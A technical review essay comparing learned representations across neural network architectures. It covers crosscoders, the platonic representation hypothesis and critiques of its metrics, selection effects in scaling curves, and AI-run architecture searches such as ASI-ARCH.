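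The researchers therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. This recovered more of the exclusive concepts, but usually also mislabelled more shared ones as exclusive. They accept these errors because they want to find unexpected behaviour in new models, and they consider missing a difference worse than raising a false alarm. So the number of shared features a crosscoder finds depends partly on how its designers divided the dictionary.

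Researchers compared Llama and Qwen models of 8 billion weights, with 5% of the dictionary reserved. They found a feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions only in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism only in Llama. Both models are transformers, so these differences almost certainly come from training data or later fine-tuning.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested whether the shared features have the same effect in both models. They started with a direction, found without the crosscoder, that makes Llama flatter the user. They used the shared features to translate it into Qwen's activations, and adding it there made Qwen flatter the user too. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the matched directions affect behaviour in similar ways. Nobody seems to have published such a test between a transformer and a recurrent model.

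With other shared dictionaries, it is unclear whether the method finds agreement between models or creates it. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained one dictionary on three vision transformers and compared it with a separate autoencoder for each. Only 38%, 26% and 23% of the shared dictionary's concepts also appeared in the separate autoencoders. The overlap was much more than chance would produce, and some of the mismatch must be ordinary variation between autoencoders, but a dictionary trained on a single model would not contain most of the shared concepts.

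*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem directly on four language models with about a billion weights each. In an earlier method, all the models jointly determine which features are active, so the same features are necessarily active in every model. Correlations between models were high under that rule but dropped when each model determined its own active features. Ognev and colleagues instead let a single model determine the active features half of the time during training. When each model then determined its own, the correlations were 1.8 times as high as those between separate autoencoders matched afterwards, and the shared dictionary of features still explained 96.6% as much of the activations' variance as separate dictionaries did. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary is possible for the models they tested.

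Even then, a "shared" feature may not be the same in every model. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that such methods give a concept the same number in every model while each model keeps its own version of the concept. Published examples can also overstate the agreement. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), which trained a shared autoencoder on four language models, states that the features it displays are high-agreement cases and not a random sample.

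Researchers could separate the effect of architecture from these biases by training a crosscoder with reserved places twice, once on Mamba and Pythia and once on two Pythia models with different seeds. The method would favor shared features equally in both cases. If many more exclusive features clearly affected behaviour in the first pair than in the second, the difference would probably come from the architecture.

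## Does the platonic representation hypothesis hold across architectures?

The best-known tests of the platonic representation hypothesis mostly compare transformers with other transformers, so they can't show whether it holds across architectures. In these tests, better networks match more closely in which inputs they represent as similar, even after a correction for chance, but they match much less closely in how similar those inputs are. Better evidence about architecture comes from vision, where convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks come to resemble the primate visual system about equally well once they have enough training data. But untrained networks can also score highly on the usual measures, so a high score doesn't prove that two networks have learned the same thing.

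### The hypothesis and its proposed causes

Researchers can compare how two networks arrange a whole set of inputs, rather than matching their features one by one. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that these arrangements are becoming more alike, and that networks with different objectives, training data and types of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". A photograph of a dog on a beach and a caption describing it are two records of the same event, and a network that models either kind of record well has to capture something about the events behind them. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall.

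Huh and colleagues propose three causes:

- Many tasks: fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for one, so more tasks and more data leave fewer possible solutions.
- Capacity: a large network is more likely than a small one to be able to express the best representation, if there is one.
- Simplicity bias: a large network could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but training favors simple solutions, and the bias may get stronger as networks grow.

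Capacity is the factor most directly related to architecture. Two small networks with different designs may fall short of the best representation in different ways. If both designs can express that representation when they are large enough, more scale and better training should make their representations more similar.

The paper also works out what a shared endpoint could look like. Take a network that learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. It assigns a vector f(a) to each observation a, and under some assumptions its best solution satisfies

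f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If lightning and thunderclouds occur together 20 times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is about 3. A network trained only on pictures and another trained only on captions would both arrive at 3, because the events behind the pictures and the captions are the same. The equation contains nothing about architecture, so every design that reaches the optimum ends up with the same table of dot products.

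This argument works only if every event has exactly one picture and one caption. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture easily conveys a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech". When they gave language models more detailed captions, their alignment with vision models rose, as we would expect if missing information were part of the problem.

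*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations can't converge to the proposed endpoint because it isn't a representation. The equation partly answers this objection, since two networks can share a table of dot products. The equation also implies that fully converged networks should agree on every similarity, not just on which inputs are closest.

### How to score two representations

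Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment measures how often two networks place the same inputs close together. Suppose each network turns each of five pictures into a single number (real networks produce hundreds or thousands of numbers per picture), and we look at each picture's two nearest neighbours.

| Picture | Position in A | Two nearest in A | Position in B | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
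| Cat | 0 | dog, wolf | 25 | dog, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Dog | 2 | wolf, cat | 20 | cat, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Wolf | 3 | dog, cat | 0 | dog, cat | 2 of 2 |
| Car | 9 | bus, wolf | 70 | bus, cat | 1 of 2 |
| Bus | 10 | car, wolf | 60 | car, cat | 1 of 2 |

The networks share 8 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.8. The order of the neighbours doesn't affect the score, and neither would multiplying all of B's positions by ten. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average by chance, where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. That is 0.5 in this example, but about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

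Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses all the similarities instead of only the closest ones. For each network, we make a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs and shift its entries so that each row and column averages zero. If K and L are the two tables, then

CKA = Σ K_ij·L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. The result is 1 if the tables are proportional to each other. The five pictures give 0.69, partly because B puts the wolf much further from the cat and the dog than A does.

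Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They then switched to the neighbour score, arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The reason is sensible, but they changed the measure after seeing the result, so independent checks are especially important.

### What the original experiments compared

In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, measuring how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours two models had in common. They grouped the models by how many of 19 classification tasks each could solve. The representations of the models that solved the most tasks were more similar to one another than those of the weaker models.

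This collection includes 17 vision transformers and 61 convolutional networks, which are very different designs. However, 49 of the convolutional networks are copies of one small design, trained with the same objective on different datasets, many of them artificial. The transformers include much larger models and learned from broader data. Architecture therefore changes together with size, data and objective. If most of the strong models are transformers, some of their agreement could come from their shared architecture.

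The second experiment compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models. The researchers scored how well each pair of layers aligned and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision models, and those with higher alignment did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

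The highest score was about 0.16, so the two models shared an average of 1.6 of each input's ten neighbours. That is about 16 times the chance level of 0.01, but far from the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

All of the main language and vision models in this experiment are transformers. The experiment shows that a transformer trained on text and one trained on images learn somewhat similar representations, which is surprising given how different their data are. But the models differ in data, modality and scale, while their basic architecture is nearly the same.

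### How size inflates the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles to each other, so in a very wide network with random activations, each input's representation is similar only to itself. Two such networks have similar tables of dot products, with large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so CKA gives them a high similarity score.

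If two networks represent each of n inputs with independent random vectors of d entries, their expected CKA is about d/(n + d). The table uses n = 1,024, the number of inputs in the image and caption experiment.

| Entries per vector | CKA of unrelated random vectors | Neighbour score of the same vectors (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
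| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The baseline is lower for real activations than for random vectors, because real activations vary along fewer directions, but it still tends to rise with width. The neighbour score almost entirely avoids this problem because researchers use the same k for every network.

Depth adds a second bias when researchers report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while a 12-layer and an 80-layer network have 960. The best of 960 scores tends to be higher than the best of 144, even if all the scores are due to chance.

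Gröger and colleagues correct for both biases by shuffling. They keep the images in place, assign the captions to them at random, and find the best score over all layers again. Repeating this many times shows which scores networks of this width and depth reach without any real relationship. If τ is the threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

s_cal = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

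or zero if the observed score s is below τ. An observed CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, for example, becomes 0.17.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models from the same families Huh and colleagues used. Before calibration, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, and the correlation for another global measure fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed at about 0.85. The researchers conclude that size caused most of the apparent global convergence, but that the agreement about neighbours is real. A comparison of video models with language models showed the same pattern, although the neighbour score rose clearly only for the larger video models.

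Calibrated scores also showed no agreement on the distances between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker version of the hypothesis, which they call Aristotelian, in which networks converge only on which inputs are neighbours. The lack of agreement on distances is a problem for the equation above, which predicts agreement on every dot product. But the equation applies to an idealised world and one kind of training, so the hypothesis could still hold in another form.

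### Do networks agree about more than close neighbours?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the calibration but disputes the conclusion that only local structure converges. Unlike CKA, the neighbour score looks only at nearby inputs and ignores exact distances. If networks agree on the neighbour score but not on CKA, either difference could be the reason.

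To separate them, the researchers needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used minimum spanning trees. Each tree joins all 1,024 inputs into a single network, using 1,023 links with the smallest possible total length. The researchers built one tree for each representation and measured the share of links that two trees have in common. After calibration, this score exceeded chance in all 204 pairs of models and, like the neighbour score, generally rose with model size.

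They then added distance to both measures. A link or neighbour that two networks share now counts fully only if both give it the same relative length, with the weight

w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

where D_A and D_B are the two lengths after rescaling and τ (here a tolerance, not the threshold from before) sets how much mismatch is acceptable. With τ = 0.1, a length that is 10% greater in one network gets a weight of 0.39. At this setting, the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score 35%. With τ = 0.01 both kept less than 6%. The rise with model size also flattened as the requirement became stricter.

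| | Gröger and colleagues | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs are close neighbours | Agreement rises with ability | Agreement rises with size |
| Global structure | Trend in CKA and similar measures mostly disappears | Agreement on the links of the spanning tree rises with size |
| Exact distances | No agreement between close neighbours | Agreement weakens at both scales as the test gets stricter |
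| What converges, on their account | Local neighbourhoods | Relations between inputs at both scales, but much less their distances |

The two studies agree on almost every measurement, and both find that exact distances converge poorly. They still disagree on whether the tree counts as global structure. I think it does only in part. If no two distances are equal, the tree always links each input to its single nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The tree score therefore partly measures the same thing as the neighbour score, which helps explain why their rank correlation across the 204 pairs is 0.97. Scoring only the longer links that join separate clusters would be a better test of global structure.

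The loss of agreement at strict settings is also less serious than it looks. With τ = 1, the neighbour score keeps 86% of its value, which corresponds to a typical length mismatch of around 17%. Nobody would expect independently trained networks to match every distance to within 1%. But distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway, so a 17% mismatch isn't necessarily close agreement.

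Neither study compares architectures. Both use vision transformers and transformer language models, like the experiment they re-examine.

### Why untrained networks can look alike

A correction for chance doesn't separate what networks learn from what they have in common before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 transformer language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. It then repeated the comparison with untrained versions, whose weights were random.

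| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |

The untrained networks were more alike than the trained ones on both measures. Untrained networks can score 0.864, so we can't infer from a high score that training has led two networks to the same model of reality. Usama and Chang go further and conclude that training drives networks apart from a similar starting point.

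Calibration would answer part of this. Random vectors with 4,096 entries, a typical width for models with seven billion weights, have an expected CKA of about 0.84 on 800 inputs. Much of the untrained networks' CKA score could therefore be inflation, which shuffling would remove. The neighbour overlap of 0.592 would remain high after calibration, because the overlap expected by chance is less than 0.01 with five neighbours among 800 problems.

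The shuffling test can't control for this agreement because the agreement comes from the inputs. An untrained transformer gives each token a random vector and spreads its attention fairly evenly over the text, so its output is roughly a scrambled average of the tokens. Two problems that share many words therefore get similar outputs in almost any untrained network. This explanation is my own, but it would account for the result without any learning. Shuffling pairs one network's output for a problem with the other's output for a different problem, so the test only shows that the networks respond to the same text.

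This objection applies less to the comparison between images and captions. A photograph and its caption share no pixels or words, so untrained networks should represent them with little similarity. Testing untrained vision and language models in the same way would be a simple check.

Subtracting the untrained score from the trained score would also be wrong. Untrained networks may group texts by shared words, while trained ones group them by meaning, and these different groupings can produce equal scores. The score also depends on which layers are compared. In the middle layers, the trained models reached a CKA of 0.944, higher than the untrained average. CKA was 0.875 in layers before the point where a simple classifier could predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in layers after it. The trained average of 0.612 probably combines high similarity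 in the middle layers with low similarity in the late ones.

Usama and Chang found that networks' representations were more alike on hard problems than on easy ones. This is a further difficulty for the hypothesis, because if networks become alike by representing reality well, they should agree most on problems they can solve. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. They suggest that hard problems spread attention more evenly over the text, which makes the networks' activations more alike. Their evidence is a correlation of only about −0.4 between attention spread and the number of models that solved a problem.

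### Tests that change the architecture

The best-controlled comparison of architectures measures networks' similarity to the brain rather than to each other. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks to classify images, including vision transformers and several families of convolutional network, one with recurrent connections. They trained each family on subsets of the same datasets, from one image per category to the full set, so the effects of data and architecture can be separated.

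To score a network, the researchers showed it images that monkeys had seen while electrodes recorded their neurons. They used 90% of the images to fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from the network's activations, then measured how well its predictions correlated with the responses to the remaining 10%. They separately compared the network's mistakes in recognising objects with those of primates to produce another score.

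With little data, architecture made a large difference. Standard convolutional networks matched the brain fairly well even before training, and the recurrent one did best when data were scarce. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, started much lower and needed more images before they improved. With more data, all the families approached similar scores. The choice of data still mattered, since training on handwritten digits hardly improved the match.

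This result matches the hypothesis's prediction that different architectures approach a common level, though some need more data to reach it. It also shows again that an untrained network can score well.

However, two networks can match the brain equally well without matching each other. If each predicts half of the variation in the neurons' responses, they may be predicting different halves. The match with neurons also levelled off well short of perfect, at

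S = 0.48 − 0.55·C^(−0.16)

where S is the score and C is the training compute in units of 10^13 operations. The match with behaviour followed 1 − 1.4·C^(−0.06) and showed no sign of levelling off, although halving the remaining gap would take about 100,000 times as much compute. If networks are converging on a single best representation, then either it differs from the one in the monkey's brain or these networks and datasets can't reach it.

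*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 networks trained on EEG, recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. The networks come from five families, including FEMBA, a state-space model that uses Mamba layers. The researchers ran the networks on recordings from six people watching the same television series and tested how well the networks' activations predicted standard properties of the signal, such as its power in different frequency bands.

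EEG signals change smoothly, so two networks' representations can appear similar just because nearby moments resemble each other. To account for this, Waehner and colleagues estimated the chance level by shifting one recording in time against the other, which keeps the smoothness but breaks the correspondence. Ordinary shuffling would destroy the smoothness and set the chance level too low. Against this stricter baseline, all 78 pairs of networks from different families shared more neighbours than chance would explain, and 75 also exceeded chance on CKA.

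Within a family, the networks that predicted the signal's properties better also aligned more closely with other families, on both measures. The number of weights did not consistently predict alignment. Global similarity therefore persisted here, unlike in the image and caption experiment. But the main analysis removes average differences between families, where an effect of architecture would appear, so it doesn't measure how much changing the architecture reduces alignment.

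Other evidence suggests that architecture still matters. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tests networks that predict how an environment will change. It reports support for convergence, but also constraints associated with the networks' architecture.

### Translating between networks without paired examples

If two networks arrange texts in the same way, we should be able to match their representations without knowing which vectors belong to the same text. This is like aligning two maps of the same country, drawn in different projections and without place names, using only the pattern of towns.

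Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a system called vec2vec to do this for text encoders, which turn a whole passage into one vector (an embedding). A small adapter for each encoder and a shared translator map the vectors into a common space. Training uses no pairs of vectors from the same text. The table gives results for translating one encoder's vectors into those of another, called GTR. For each translated vector, the researchers ranked 8,192 candidate texts by similarity.

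| Method | Cosine similarity to the true vector | Correct text ranked first | Average rank of the correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.2 |
| Optimal transport (a standard way to match two sets of points) | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| Naive baseline | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |

The naive baseline does about as badly as guessing, which would give an average rank of about 4,100, so the original vectors are not directly comparable. The method in the second row has a cosine similarity of 0.70, which isn't far below 0.80, yet it almost never identifies the right text, so similarity scores alone can be misleading.

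The vec2vec result is stronger evidence of shared structure than a neighbour score of 0.16, because vec2vec identifies nearly every text from the arrangement of the vectors alone. The result is consistent with the finding that distances agree poorly, since the adapters can stretch and bend the space to make the vectors fit. The test texts came from the same dataset as the training texts, and a translator may do worse on unfamiliar material.

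Like the others, this result is limited as evidence about architecture because GTR and GTE, another encoder in the experiments, are both transformers. A successful translation between a transformer's vectors and those of a purely recurrent encoder would be much more informative.

### What the hypothesis would mean for architecture

If the hypothesis is true, architecture mainly determines how much data and compute a network needs to reach the shared representation. Huh and colleagues describe scale as sufficient for convergence but not necessarily efficient. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with one architecture needing many times as much compute as another, and it gives no reason to expect equal scaling exponents.

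The hypothesis also can't apply to an architecture that can't hold the necessary information. Huh and colleagues suggest that a more careful version would cap alignment according to the information in the inputs and the capacity of each model. A purely recurrent network has a fixed memory, which would limit its alignment with other models on long random texts.

Even among capable designs, equal predictions don't guarantee equal representations. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studied this question for abstract machines that keep a hidden state and produce outputs in response to inputs. In general, two such machines can behave identically even if their hidden states have very different structures. But if the state is a vector, every update is linear, and the machine is the smallest one that produces its behaviour, its hidden states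 are unique up to a change of coordinates. A small change in behaviour then changes the structure only slightly.

Architectures would converge if training led each of them to something close to this smallest description, a tendency similar to the proposed simplicity bias. Cifuentes considers this plausible for modern networks, but notes that no experiment has yet found such linear machines inside them.

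Some of the similarity between today's networks may also come from their developers' choices. Huh and colleagues point out that developers often aim for human-like performance and prefer designs that run well on existing hardware. These preferences would make networks more alike even if there were no best representation to find. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that part of the measured alignment may reflect spurious correlations, and that networks may share a statistical model of whatever produces their data without recovering reality itself. This weaker claim is enough for comparing architectures, because it makes the same prediction as the original hypothesis about two designs trained on the same text.

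Researchers could test that prediction by training Mamba, an LSTM and a transformer on the same text at several sizes, calculating calibrated neighbour scores between them, and repeating the comparison with untrained copies. If the hypothesis is right, the score between a Mamba model and a transformer should approach the score between two transformers with different random seeds as the models grow. Wang and colleagues found feature matches already close to that level, but their models were all small, so the results can't show whether the gap closes with scale.

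## Can results from today's architectures be extended to designs not yet tried?

Results from today's architectures are a reasonable guide to similar designs but a poor guide to very different ones. The networks researchers have compared were all selected in the same kind of way, share most of their parts and run on the same chips, so their results would tend to agree even if very different designs behaved differently. AI systems have recently begun to search for new architectures and have so far produced variations on known ones. But researchers set up these searches in ways that keep them close to their starting point, so the results don't show that nothing else would work.

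### The case for unfamiliar successors

Some people expect AI systems to take over AI research and produce successors whose design we wouldn't recognise. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) comes close to this view. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will reach parity with human researchers, meaning that a company would make as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human staff.
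2. Research will then speed up. AI systems will probably invent techniques as important as the transformer, and may invent a whole new paradigm.
3. No textbooks, blog posts or code by people will exist for these techniques when AI systems start using them.

The conclusion is that leading AI systems may come to depend on designs that appear nowhere in human writing.

People may be able to recognise a design that nobody has written about yet. The transformer was new in 2017, and other researchers could understand the paper. To conclude that untried designs will be unrecognisable, we need a further premise, for example that AI systems will change their designs faster than people can study them, or that the best designs have no simple description.

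Forethought also describes a pressure in the opposite direction, which it calls a paradigm tax. Today's models are good at working with transformers because their training data includes millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use them. Only a few AI-written papers would cover a new technique, so the same models would be worse at working with it. Companies would adopt the technique only if the gain outweighed this disadvantage, and might otherwise "steer away from promising new techniques altogether". Forethought expects the tax to slow progress rather than stop it, since AI systems could write their own training material about new techniques.

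### The case for convergent design

The opposing argument is that an efficient learner leaves its designer little freedom. People usually make this argument in pieces, which fit together like this:

1. Physics limits how fast signals can travel, so every efficient computer has to keep data close to where it uses them.
2. Chips run a few kinds of operation very fast, above all large matrix multiplications, so designs based on other operations can't compete.
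3. All learners train on data with the same structure, so they have to capture the same patterns.

The conclusion is that any efficient learner will end up with a similar design. Huh and colleagues, who proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, hold a version of the third premise and mention hardware as another source of similarity. But they draw the weaker conclusion that representations converge.

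Sandberg (2018) reviewed the physical limits on computing speed and found that processing is still far from them, although communication already runs at its limit. He thought that better algorithms might bring gains as large as those from faster processing, and that these gains are hard to predict or bound.

The hardware premise is true in the short run, because new chips take years to design and manufacture, but over a longer period the chips can change too. *ArchAgent* (2026) describes an AI system that writes rules for which data a processor should discard when its cache is full, and tests them in a simulator. These rules are a small part of a processor's design, but a more capable system might redesign the network and the chip together.

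The third premise supports a conclusion about predictions more than one about design, since an abacus and a pocket calculator give the same sums.

### Why agreement among tested designs is weak evidence

Researchers publish scaling curves mainly for designs that have already done well. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ArchSpace* that the companies behind models such as DeepSeek and Qwen rarely report which ideas they abandoned, or why. Academic groups often can't afford more than a comparison at one small scale.

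Selection alone can make scaling curves look parallel. Suppose that laboratories drop every design that needs more than twice as much compute as the best one at any scale they test. For any two survivors, the compute multiplier then lies between ½ and 2 at each of these scales, so it can change by at most a factor of 4. Since the multiplier is proportional to C^(1 − a1/a2), tests between 10^18 and 10^20 operations leave only pairs with

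100^|1 − a1/a2| ≤ 4

which means that the exponents differ by at most about 30%. If one survivor has an exponent of 0.05, the others lie roughly between 0.035 and 0.065. If the tests cover a ten-thousandfold range of compute, the difference is at most about 15%. The survivors' curves would be this similar no matter how widely the exponents of the discarded designs varied.

The designs that have survived are also similar to one another. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An et al., 2026) describes how recurrent designs have developed. DeltaNet corrects old entries in its memory instead of just adding new ones, Gated DeltaNet adds a forget gate, and Gated DeltaNet-2, from 2026, controls erasing and writing separately. Each step changes one or two design choices and leaves most possible designs untried.

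Nearly all the language models in these comparisons also have feedforward layers and residual connections, and learn by gradient descent from similar human text. Because the designs have so much in common, testing ten of them provides much less evidence about untried designs than ten independent tests would. Where designs differed more, as they did among networks that predict atomic forces, the scaling exponents varied almost threefold.

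Agreement between architectures would be more convincing if researchers measured a random sample of workable designs instead of the most successful ones, or included networks that don't learn by gradient descent or that suit other chips. A theory that correctly predicted the scaling exponents of new designs would help most, because it would give a reason to expect agreement outside the sample.

ArchSpace, a public platform for architecture research, would solve part of the problem. Contributors record failed trials as well as successful ones, and compare each new design with a baseline trained on the same data at five compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. They then train models with a billion weights on about 160 billion tokens to see whether any gain holds at that scale.

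However, unfamiliar designs take far more compute to test this way. If a design closely resembles the baseline, contributors can reuse the baseline's settings and train one model per budget, which takes 1.44 × 10^20 operations in total. If it doesn't, a fair test should search over model size, learning rate and batch size. With four to six model sizes and a 4 × 4 grid of learning rates and batch sizes at each budget, that takes 64 to 96 times as much compute. A group with little compute therefore has good reason to propose something close to the baseline.

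### Two readings of the parallel curves

Two commenters in online forum discussions drew different lessons from the similarity of current designs. One was quite certain that hugely superior architectures exist, with better scaling exponents or better constants, but was less sure that any design is far better on both. In this commenter's view, current architectures are too alike to reveal such differences. All are big stacks of feedforward computation. Networks can fail to carry the training signal in many ways, but those that keep it from exploding or fading look much the same, and their inductive biases stop mattering at fairly small scales.

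The other commenter pointed to a plot from the paper that introduced Mamba. In it, five designs, including GPT-3, Mamba and the recurrent network RWKV, differed only about sixfold in the compute they needed to predict text equally well, and their curves tended not to cross. The commenter took this as a sign that each design's compute multiplier stays roughly constant with scale, but attributed most of the agreement to selection and left open whether the multipliers change beyond about 10^20 operations.

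At an exponent of 0.05, a sixfold difference in compute changes loss by only about 9%, so curves with slightly different slopes could easily look parallel on such a plot. Later results partly support the constant multiplier. Olmo Hybrid still had a multiplier of about 1.5 over a transformer after roughly 2.5 × 10^23 operations. The LSTM is the main counterexample, since its disadvantage grows with compute.

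The two comments are compatible because the first is about designs outside the tested set and the second is about designs inside it. A new architecture with a clearly steeper scaling curve would prove the first comment right, but more parallel curves from relatives of the transformer wouldn't refute it.

### Improvements that look worthless in small tests

An architecture with a better exponent can still perform worse at small scale. Suppose a standard design has an exponent of 0.05, a new one has 0.06, and both have the same reducible loss at 10^20 operations. With less compute than that, the new design would have the higher loss.

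| Compute of the standard design | Compute the new design needs to match it | New design relative to standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 2.2 times as much |
| 10^20 | 10^20 | The same |
| 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^22 | About a third |
| 10^26 | 10^25 | A tenth |

A laboratory that tested both designs only at 10^18 operations would reject the new one and miss a tenfold saving at 10^26 operations. Current training runs are about that size, according to Forethought's August essay on scale-dependent algorithms.

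Testing at several budgets can reveal an improvement like this. At 10^18 operations, the new design's reducible loss is 4.7% higher. If the reducible part is a quarter of the total loss, the gap is about 1.2% of the total, several times the average error of 0.1% to 0.2% in ArchSpace's fits. Researchers could therefore measure the gap narrowing as compute grows and extrapolate the trend. Extrapolation wouldn't work for a design whose advantage appears only past some threshold, such as a text length that none of the tests reach.

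Small tests can miss benefits that appear at larger scale. Forethought's essay gives a real example from the training procedure rather than the architecture. The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training text is about as good as the older rule at 10^20 operations, but it reduces the compute needed by a factor of ten or more in the largest runs. Small tests can also make a change look too good. Forethought cites a paper on data filtering in which removing low-quality text helped at small scale, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

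More compute should make it easier to notice improvements whose benefits grow with scale. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, even a very bad implementation would now obviously beat an LSTM, because it might still be 100 times more efficient, rather than 1,000 times. If so, larger training runs may reveal the advantages of designs that are not worth using today, and past progress is a weak guide to what researchers will find. Forethought regards this account as uncertain, but the possibility weakens any argument that nothing better than the transformer exists because small experiments have found nothing much better.

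### What AI-run architecture search has found

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment, in which a system called ASI-ARCH used language models to propose changes to DeltaNet, write the code, train the networks and analyse the results. The paper first appeared as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, a reference to the program that beat a Go champion.

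ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million weights each. The researchers scaled about 150 of the better designs up to 340 million weights and counted 105 of them as state of the art in their comparison. They then trained five designs with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens. The best averaged 52.0% on 14 tests, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba-2.

This is a small gain. Other researchers regard Gated DeltaNet as an improvement on DeltaNet, yet it scored 50.5% in the same comparison, so differences of half a point may be noise. The five new networks trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. DeltaNet could have trained on 1.2 to 1.5 times as much text in the same time.

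Xu and colleagues emphasise that the number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. We would expect this if a fairly constant share of proposals beats a fixed baseline, and 1,350 of the 1,773 proposals passed the first stage. The count alone doesn't show that the best design keeps improving.

Most of the 105 winning designs split the computation into parallel paths, for example for copying, nearby context and distant context, and use learned gates to control how much each path contributes. Another language model sorted the ideas in these designs by origin and attributed 49% to published research, 45% to the system's own experiments and 7% to original invention. It classed 10% of the ideas in the less successful designs as original.

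Later researchers have treated ASI-ARCH as evidence that such a pipeline works, but its architectures have not become a standard starting point. Liu and colleagues cite it as an earlier demonstration, but they started from Gated DeltaNet-2 and compared their result only with that network and two related ones. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, so it does not appear to be an independent replication. However, Xu and colleagues ran two shorter searches with a different language model, and these searches progressed at nearly the same rate.

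Other searches have also stayed close to known designs. In *Language Modeling by Language Models*, Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) generated 1,162 designs and tested them at sizes from 14 million to 350 million weights, with fewer designs tested at each larger size. The best designs beat known networks such as GPT-2 and Mamba-2 on six of nine benchmarks. Testing this way saves compute, but it would probably discard a design that is better only at large sizes.

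*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim about scaling, which is that a transformer found by AI agents "scales 54%" faster than Llama 3.2. If this means that its exponent is 54% larger, its compute advantage would grow about elevenfold with every thousandfold increase in compute. That would be a larger difference in slope than Gundlach and colleagues found between the LSTM and the transformer, so the claim needs independent replication. The agents found 14 designs in total, all transformers or hybrids of transformers and Mamba. With a billion weights, two of these were 2.4% and 3.8% more accurate than Llama 3.2 on standard tests. When the agents wrote new attention mechanisms instead, the results came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human designs on two long-text tasks but didn't beat them.

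The search by Liu and colleagues used 16 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each with background material from a different scientific field. The agents could change the recurrent layer but not the number of layers, their width or the feedforward network. The best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector to Gated DeltaNet-2's table of keys and values. The vector contributes the same information to every query. Each prediction error updates the vector first, and the error that remains then updates the table.

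| | Gated DeltaNet-2, 150 million | Context-First, 150 million | Gated DeltaNet-2, 1.3 billion | Context-First, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 34.9 | 33.8 | 16.1 | 15.7 |
| Common-sense tests | 43.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| Synthetic retrieval | 25.8% | 29.8% | 66.9% | 67.3% |

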